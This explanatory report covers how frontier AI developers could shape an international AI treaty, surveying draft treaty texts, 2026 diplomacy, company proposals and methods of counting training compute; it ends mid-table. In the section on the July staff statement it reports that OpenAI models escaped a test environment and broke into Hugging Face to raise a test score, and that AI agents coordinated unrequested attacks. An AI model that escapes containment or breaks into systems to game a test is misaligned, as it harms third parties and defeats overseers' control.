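# Roles frontier AI developers could play in drafting an international AI agreement

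## What an AI agreement would contain and why its drafters need the developers

An international AI agreement is any arrangement between states that limits AI development or sets conditions on it. It can be a binding treaty or a looser political commitment. No agreement yet restrains the training of the most capable models, but researchers have drafted several, and in 2026 heads of government took up the subject. A few companies hold much of the information a drafter would need, including how much computing a model took, how the machines are wired together, and what an inspector could learn by looking at them. These companies are the frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The agreement would bind these same companies.

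### Training, weights, compute and data centers

A developer makes a model by training it. Software runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Nobody writes the resulting behavior by hand. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Once training ends, the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and governments cannot use a treaty to recover those copies afterward.

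Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to produce a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A regulator can also estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Most proposals therefore use compute as a rough stand-in for danger.

The work happens in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the power, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. An agreement is only conceivable because so few companies supply this hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the lithography machines those chips require. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that international rules could focus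 on five to ten companies, as long as progress kept depending on increasing amounts of compute.

### The parts of a draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The institute wants development toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) halted, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, but the text is still a good example because milder proposals contain many of the same parts.

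**Scope.** Each state promises not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Inspectors could not apply the formal definition, an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so Scher and colleagues presume that any unauthorized development beyond the agreement's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. They also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Without these restrictions, a cap on compute would become less effective, since the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold a year.

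**Thresholds.** States ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

**Declarations.** Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists each cluster's location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. The state must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before any training run above the lower limit, it must report all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute.

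**Inspections.** American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve such a run in writing before it begins. Checks on declared data centers are continuous and may include cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to see whether the results match. Suspected secret sites are subject to challenge inspections, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, with access due within 24 hours. Challenge inspections need consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection of its own territory.

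A technical body can grant exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the upper limit. Research on specific applications stays unrestricted. Sensitive sites, including military ones, may be subject to less physical access and more automated checks.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from carrying data or storage devices out of a training facility and requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets. It also requires that body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so that each can verify compliance for itself. An American developer would notice that its reported training code could end up with Chinese verifiers. The draft does not reconcile this sharing requirement with its protection of commercial secrets.

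**The secretariat** is the same technical body, under a Director-General. It receives declarations, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to definitions and limits. It can make urgent changes immediately, but they need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

Other proposals differ most over what happens above the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most start from a compute threshold, though the suggested figures differ by a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals would allow supervised development above the threshold, others would reserve it for a joint international laboratory, and a few add a higher threshold at which all development would stop. Scholefield and colleagues favor a conditional treaty, under which a developer could go past the threshold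 if auditors were satisfied with its models, information security and internal governance. If the auditors were not satisfied, a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause.

That treaty would be less restrictive than the Scher draft, but it would probably need more from the developers. A ban can work largely by counting chips and operations, while a conditional permit depends on evaluating a particular model. Scholefield and colleagues describe model evaluation as an immature science in which small changes in a question's wording can shift the result considerably.

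Proposals also differ on how to check compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study on which Aaron Scher also worked, that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe combines purpose-built monitoring hardware inside data centers with a separate data center that both sides trust to run calculations on private data. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors, because they think the security features of existing chips are too weak to rely on, and they expect robust on-chip controls to take another two to five years. Both plans require physical access to machines that private companies own and run, either to install equipment or to inspect them.

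### What the drafters do not know

The Scher draft leaves several gaps, marked with bracketed notes, to be filled in later annexes: the exact definition of an AI chip, how inspectors would monitor a training run, how they would watch chip factories, and how they would certify that a chip has been destroyed. It describes many of its numbers as guesses. It also charts well-known models against its thresholds, but has confident compute estimates for only some of them because developers had not published the data.

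Developers could fill many of these gaps, though chip makers would have to fill others. But a developer also has a stake in the answer for each part of an agreement.

| Part of the agreement | What drafters lack | What a developer stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which stages of development now add the most capability | A definition that misses the stage it relies on most |
| Thresholds | The compute used in past runs and planned for future ones | A limit that sits above its next model |
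| Declarations | How operators arrange chips and jobs, and how often they change them | Fewer details to report, and no early notice to rivals of its expansion |
| Inspections | Which measurements separate training from ordinary use, and how much downtime a visit causes | Cheap visits, or costly ones that smaller rivals cannot afford |
| Exemptions | Whether "safe" work differs technically from general training | An exception wide enough for its own products |
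| Confidentiality | Which details would let a competitor copy the model | Protection for real secrets, and perhaps for embarrassing facts |
| Secretariat | Who is competent to judge the evidence, and how fast methods change | Seats for its own experts, or its own methods as the standard |

The right-hand column describes incentives and is not evidence that any company has acted on them. Sometimes a developer has an incentive to say something true. For example, a developer that warns about its weights leaking may be protecting its revenue and also be correct.

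A drafter with no independent expertise cannot tell whether a developer's objection to a restriction is honest. Inspections are a good example. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference (the everyday running of a finished model) did. An inspector could therefore fit a data center with slow cables and be fairly sure that nobody was training a large model there. The companies that operate the largest clusters are best placed to say whether this still holds for the methods of late 2026, and how badly slow cables would hurt service to paying customers. But the restriction would also apply to them, so they have a reason to call it unworkable whether or not it is.

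### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no government has announced that it is negotiating treaty text to limit the training of frontier models. The existing efforts are a bilateral dialogue, a planned warning channel and a British proposal.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September meeting in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two presidents did set up regular talks and agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term, and China calls them the AI dialogue. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which falls far short of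 drafting an agreement.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

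Trump and Xi then discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that it had found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

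Britain has the more developed plan. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
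- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are headings, with little in them that could be enforced. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is supposed to supply the detail. It is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Britain's first task in the presidency will be to build consensus on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Burnham's government also wants the international agreement settled before it introduces an AI law at home, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

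American opposition could narrow what an agreement contains. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. If that position holds, an agreement could still contain standards and disclosure rules, but it would not create a secretariat like the one in the Scher draft, and existing national institutes would have to do the technical work.

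### How companies reach the drafters

States negotiate agreements, sign them and answer for breaches. Companies have no vote, so a developer that wants to affect the wording has to work through somebody else. In the Scher draft, companies appear mainly as entities within a state's jurisdiction, whose conduct that state must control. Burnham has likewise said that governments must make the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to tech companies, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

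The most direct way for developers to take part in drafting is through a national delegation. Governments consult their own industries before they settle a negotiating position, and they can bring company experts along as advisers. Two days before announcing the British proposal, for example, Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, with a call to OpenAI's Sam Altman to follow. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham asked both what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should be doing. It did not publish their answers, so the calls show that the developers had access to Burnham, but outsiders cannot tell how much influence they had.

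Technical panels are slower but influence the text more directly. Their experts advise negotiators on questions such as how to count compute, and negotiators can put the answers in an annex that few ministers will read closely. Burnham's government has asked the companies to work with the AI Security Institute on the new standards, which gives them a role in this kind of drafting before any formal panel exists.

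Companies can contribute to pilot projects by providing a site for them. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments fund trial verification efforts now, and Belfield included trial audits and inspections of data centers among the steps toward an international AI agency. A realistic trial needs a working data center, so its owner has to agree to host the trial and will have a say in what the inspectors try.

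A government or secretariat that wants staff who have trained a frontier model has to hire or borrow them from the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development.

Lobbying is the most familiar channel, and developers use it alongside the others. Enikos lists pressure from the technology giants among the difficulties facing Burnham's plan, together with American reservations and Chinese ambitions. Some lobbying is public. For example, a photograph in Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) shows Elon Musk, the founder of the AI developer xAI, speaking by video at a G20 event around the start of September. Developers have also made their own proposals for what governments should agree.

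## What the companies have proposed and signed

Anthropic and its chief executive have made the most detailed proposals, in four essays between June and November 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also proposed plans to governments. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House. In most of these documents, the companies ask governments to act. They promise less about their own conduct, and those promises are voluntary.

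### Anthropic's offer to pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI is taking over the work of building AI. By May, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. If this continues, a model could eventually design and build its own successor without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement.

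Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that safety research and public institutions can keep up. They expect Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes, all of which Favaro and Clark leave open.

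They acknowledge that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. As evidence that states can verify limits on a complex technology, they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, but such regimes took decades to build.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Anthropic could pause alone right away, but they think this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front. The offer therefore requires little of Anthropic until somebody builds a working verification system, which the company has promised to help research. Drafters can still use the offer, because a company that has publicly said which terms it would accept will find it harder to object to them later.

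### A coalition with or without China

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and asked for an American regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

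Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible testing rules, which would make compliance cheaper for companies. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei's reason is military, since he expects AI to become the main source of national power and thinks that even a three-year lead could be overwhelming.

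The two June proposals are hard to reconcile. The pause would require rival countries to stop at the same time and would probably not work without China, while Amodei's coalition would aim to stay ahead of China.

On June 17 Amodei, Hassabis and Altman took their ideas to a closed-door lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to an unnamed CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei proposed cooperating on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and leaving China out. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* credits the coalition idea to both Amodei and Hassabis. The evidence that Amodei proposed excluding China is thin because it comes from accounts of a private meeting, but the proposal matches what he had published.

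Altman instead called for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate, according to a briefing that OpenAI gave reporters. His quoted remarks do not exclude anyone. Such a forum could include China but would have little power over it. A coalition without China could restrict Chinese development only from outside, mainly by withholding chips.

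The lunch produced no binding commitments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the US could lead on standards, according to CNBC's sources. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Trump and senior officials also discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards. But five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide. The G7 Research Group observed that this episode exposed how much the other G7 members depend on American AI. It gave those members a new reason to be wary of a US-led coalition.

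China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the same day for a global AI cooperation organization open to every country, according to Quartz (2026). A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, urged the G7 to accept the executives' offer on standards, but to add governments and civil society to the process and make the results enforceable.

By mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. They also wanted the US in charge. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have, and Amodei asked for an agency that could block a release.

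### The staff statement of July 28

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now. They also do not specify what the tools are or which countries should help build them.

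akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list late on the first day. It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a rough calculation from LinkedIn headcounts, which put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

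Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Thezvi's list of key signatories does not include Altman or Hassabis.

Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said it supported the petition and linked it to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman also told reporters that he had raised the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was therefore not a staff revolt, at least at OpenAI.

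Nate Soares, of the institute that published the Scher draft, objected that saying society "may need" to buy time is a weak way to describe a danger to everyone alive. Soares wanted the signatories to talk about stopping before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the compromise, because many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". The document is good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow down, but because of that compromise, it gives a drafter almost no evidence about which limits they would accept.

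### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

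By pacing, Amodei means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training continues. Slowing down by even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could, he thinks, greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.
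2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wants government support for this step, because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

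A company can take only the first step by itself. According to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have the US and its adversaries test models for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves.

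The harder agreements would also need more information from developers. States could agree to ban weapons work without knowing much about how developers train models. A testing agreement would need tests that both sides trusted, and companies know a lot about which tests work. To set a speed limit, negotiators would first have to decide how to measure speed. A cap on training compute would not be enough, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Favaro and Clark published internal company data because public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies subject to a speed limit would hold most of the evidence about whether they were complying.

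Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison explains why a rival might agree, but it is less useful for enforcement, because inspectors could count missiles and there is no agreed unit for AI progress. Cheating could also bring a large advantage if self-improvement works as well as Amodei fears. Anthropic had made much the same point in June, when Favaro and Clark explained why an AI agreement would be harder to verify than earlier arms control agreements.

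### The United Nations and the American refusal

On September 23, Altman addressed the UN Security Council in New York, and Amodei appeared by video. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman asked for international AI standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about incidents. These requests are more modest than Amodei's speed limit and closer to what governments have since taken up. The US and China agreed on an incident channel that month, and the British proposal includes incident reporting.

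Both men told the council that a few companies should not set the limits alone, and both said their companies would slow down when safety required it. Each company had released new models in the week or so since its leader called for pacing, though Amodei's definition of pacing allows releases to continue. Neither speaker is reported to have said what would trigger a slowdown, which outsiders would need to know to hold either company to its word.

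A day earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. In June, however, his administration had been willing to discuss global standards under American leadership. It may distinguish standards that Washington leads from rules that an international body could enforce against American companies, which would fit its later opposition to new oversight bodies at the G20. If so, Altman's standards have a better chance of American support than Amodei's harder agreements, and the companies' shared preference for US leadership also suits the White House.

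### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. Internal controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop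 safety standards.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories left open turning the measures into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

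No other government is a party to the accord, so it is not an international agreement. American negotiators could still use it as a starting point, because the companies have already accepted outside audits in principle. They would need to be careful with the term "super intelligence" in its title. Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the accord uses the term for AI in general. The Scher draft uses it for the far more capable systems that it would ban.

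In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a frontier AI law: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits meant to stop AI from building its own successors unaided. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said the company had also taken first steps toward following the rest of the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize those steps over time.

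Anthropic's position had changed since June. Amodei now wanted the US to pursue safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he praised the new incident channel. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Favaro and Clark had written in June that the company would expect to join a verified pause. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant a general halt and Favaro and Clark meant a brief, conditional one. A negotiator should ask the company which kind of pause it would support.

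### Where the other developers stand

| Developer | Role in the 2026 proposals | Staff signatures, late July 28 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Verified pause, democratic coalition, speed limit | 533; company endorsed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Testing forum, standards, incident reporting | 330; company endorsed | Signed |
| Google | US-led coalition, independent testing | 191 | Signed |
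| Meta | Attended the G7 lunch | 62 | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Musk supported slowing down | Conspicuously absent | Signed |
| Mistral | Attended the G7 lunch | Some staff signed | Not a signatory |
| Chinese developers | Their government proposed an open global body | Not among the main employers | Not signatories |

Google's positions on standards and American leadership are close to Anthropic's. Fewer of its staff signed the July statement, and its most prominent part in the diplomacy has been Hassabis's appearance at the G7.

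Meta and xAI have done less to shape the international proposals, and the accord is their main commitment. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Musk joined the September calls for slower development, but thezvi noted that xAI was absent from the staff statement.

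Mistral, a French developer, sent its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to the G7 lunch, and Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Mistral employees among the signatories in July. A European company has reason to be cautious about US-led rules, especially after the June suspension. Mistral also releases open-weight models, an issue that divides the industry. The technology blogger Simon Willison noted that Anthropic declined to sign a letter on open-weight models shortly before the staff statement. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on such models, but it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's outputs.

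The clearest position on record for Chinese developers is their government's. Wang's proposal for an organization open to all would include China, but it does not show whether Chinese companies would accept outside evaluators, pre-release tests or a limit on the speed of development. American developers cannot answer for Chinese companies, and they have a commercial interest in the answer, since a rule that Chinese companies could not meet would leave them with fewer competitors.

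## Counting training compute and writing a threshold

A rule that applies above 10^26 FLOP needs an agreed method for counting FLOP. Data centers have no meter that shows the total, so someone has to calculate it from facts about the model or the machines, and the developer holds most of those facts. Some choices in the calculation change the result enough to determine whether the rule covers a model.

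### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, the software makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (for this purpose, a parameter is a weight), and the backward pass takes about four. Hence the usual formula:

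training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Regulators got this formula from the industry. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. They credit the formula to a 2020 paper whose lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

For a model with 400 billion (4×10^11) parameters and 30 trillion (3×10^13) training tokens, six times the product is 7.2×10^25 FLOP. The calculation must count only active parameters, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for any one token. If this model's total parameter count were eight times its active count, an outsider who used the total would get 5.8×10^26 FLOP, eight times the correct figure.

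The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip can do in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer ran 50,000 chips for 42 days at 40 percent utilization, and each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Forty-two days is about 3.6 million seconds, so the total is 7.3×10^25 FLOP, within one percent of the first answer.

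An inspector can count chips and days but needs the developer's records to determine utilization. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which would raise this total to 9.1×10^25. Negotiators would benefit from asking for both calculations, because a developer that understated its training data would then have to explain why its chips had done more computation than that data required.

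Even an honest count of training compute is approximate. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a treaty with a limit of 10^26 adopted the same tolerance, a developer could use 1.04×10^26 and report 8×10^25 in good faith.

### How reinforcement learning changes the total

Both calculations cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, software scores the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes the full six.

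Suppose the developer has its 400-billion-parameter model generate 30 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the best 5 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 2.4×10^25 FLOP and the training takes 1.2×10^25, so this stage adds 50% to the pretraining total.

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.2×10^25 | No |
| Every operation that updates the weights | 8.4×10^25 | No |
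| The above, plus all attempts, including discarded ones | 1.08×10^26 | Yes |

Every row describes the same model, so a treaty that specified only "10^26 FLOP of training compute" would let the developer choose which row's figure to use.

The Commission uses two of these definitions. For its lower threshold, it counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. For the higher one, it counts the cumulative total of all operations that add to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

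### Disputed items

Developers use a lot of computing on training runs that fail and on small models that test settings for a large one. The Commission leaves out exploratory work that helps a model only through what the staff learn from it, as well as safety tests and other evaluations. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, include large searches over training settings if those searches update a model's parameters. An abandoned run draws the same power as a successful one. An inspector counting from the hardware will therefore get a higher total than the developer, who then has to show which hours contributed nothing to the model.

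The Commission counts the forward passes that produced synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. This includes text the developer threw away, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, all 100 count. For distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

Under these two rules, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether its developer publishes its synthetic data. A small model with 50 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 4.5×10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU's higher threshold of 10^25. Suppose a tenth of its training text came from the 400-billion-parameter model, which wrote ten drafts for every one the developer kept. Writing the drafts took 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which brings the small model's total to 1.65×10^25, over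 the threshold. If the developer published all the drafts, the total would fall back to 4.5×10^24, because the Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Few developers would want to give rivals that much good training data, but a state-backed one might.

There is a decent reason to leave out the compute used to train the larger model. If it counted, every distilled model's total would include it, and a small model built to run on a phone could count as a frontier system. But leaving it out allows a developer to train one very large model, declare it, and then produce many capable small ones that stay under the threshold.

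If the original developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further after it is finished), the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to its total. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For the model in the worked example, a third is 3.6×10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's higher threshold. A company that does not know the original total and cannot estimate it faces a much lower limit, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model is above the higher threshold. Companies that modify other developers' models therefore benefit when those developers publish their compute.

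Scher and colleagues are far stricter here and would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. They chose this limit with existing models in mind, including open-weight ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their main limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements. Read literally, the post-training limit applies to each run separately, so a company could ask for approval of several runs just below it. The Commission's cumulative count would prevent that.

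Developers sometimes merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights that went into the merger. If the merged models are branches of one earlier training run, a drafter has to decide whether to count the shared compute once or twice.

The last item is number precision. Chips can calculate with shorter, less exact numbers to save time, and an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues use either the raw count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower its total by switching formats. Inspectors can apply either rule if they know the format. An inspector who knows only that 50,000 H100s ran at 40 percent utilization for 42 days could not tell whether the total was 7.3×10^25 FLOP, from 16-bit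 training, or 1.45×10^26, from 8-bit training. Only the second total exceeds a 10^26 limit.

### Existing thresholds

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure after deciding that some of the models it had used for comparison were non-commercial research projects. It then checked the new figure against eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore describes how much compute was normal for models of that size in 2025, and nobody had found that models became more dangerous at that level.

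The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer has to estimate training compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. It may argue for an exemption because the model is less capable than expected for its training compute, but it must supply the evidence and cannot cite its safeguards as a reason.

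California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so it would probably cover the model in the worked example. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

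| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | What counts |
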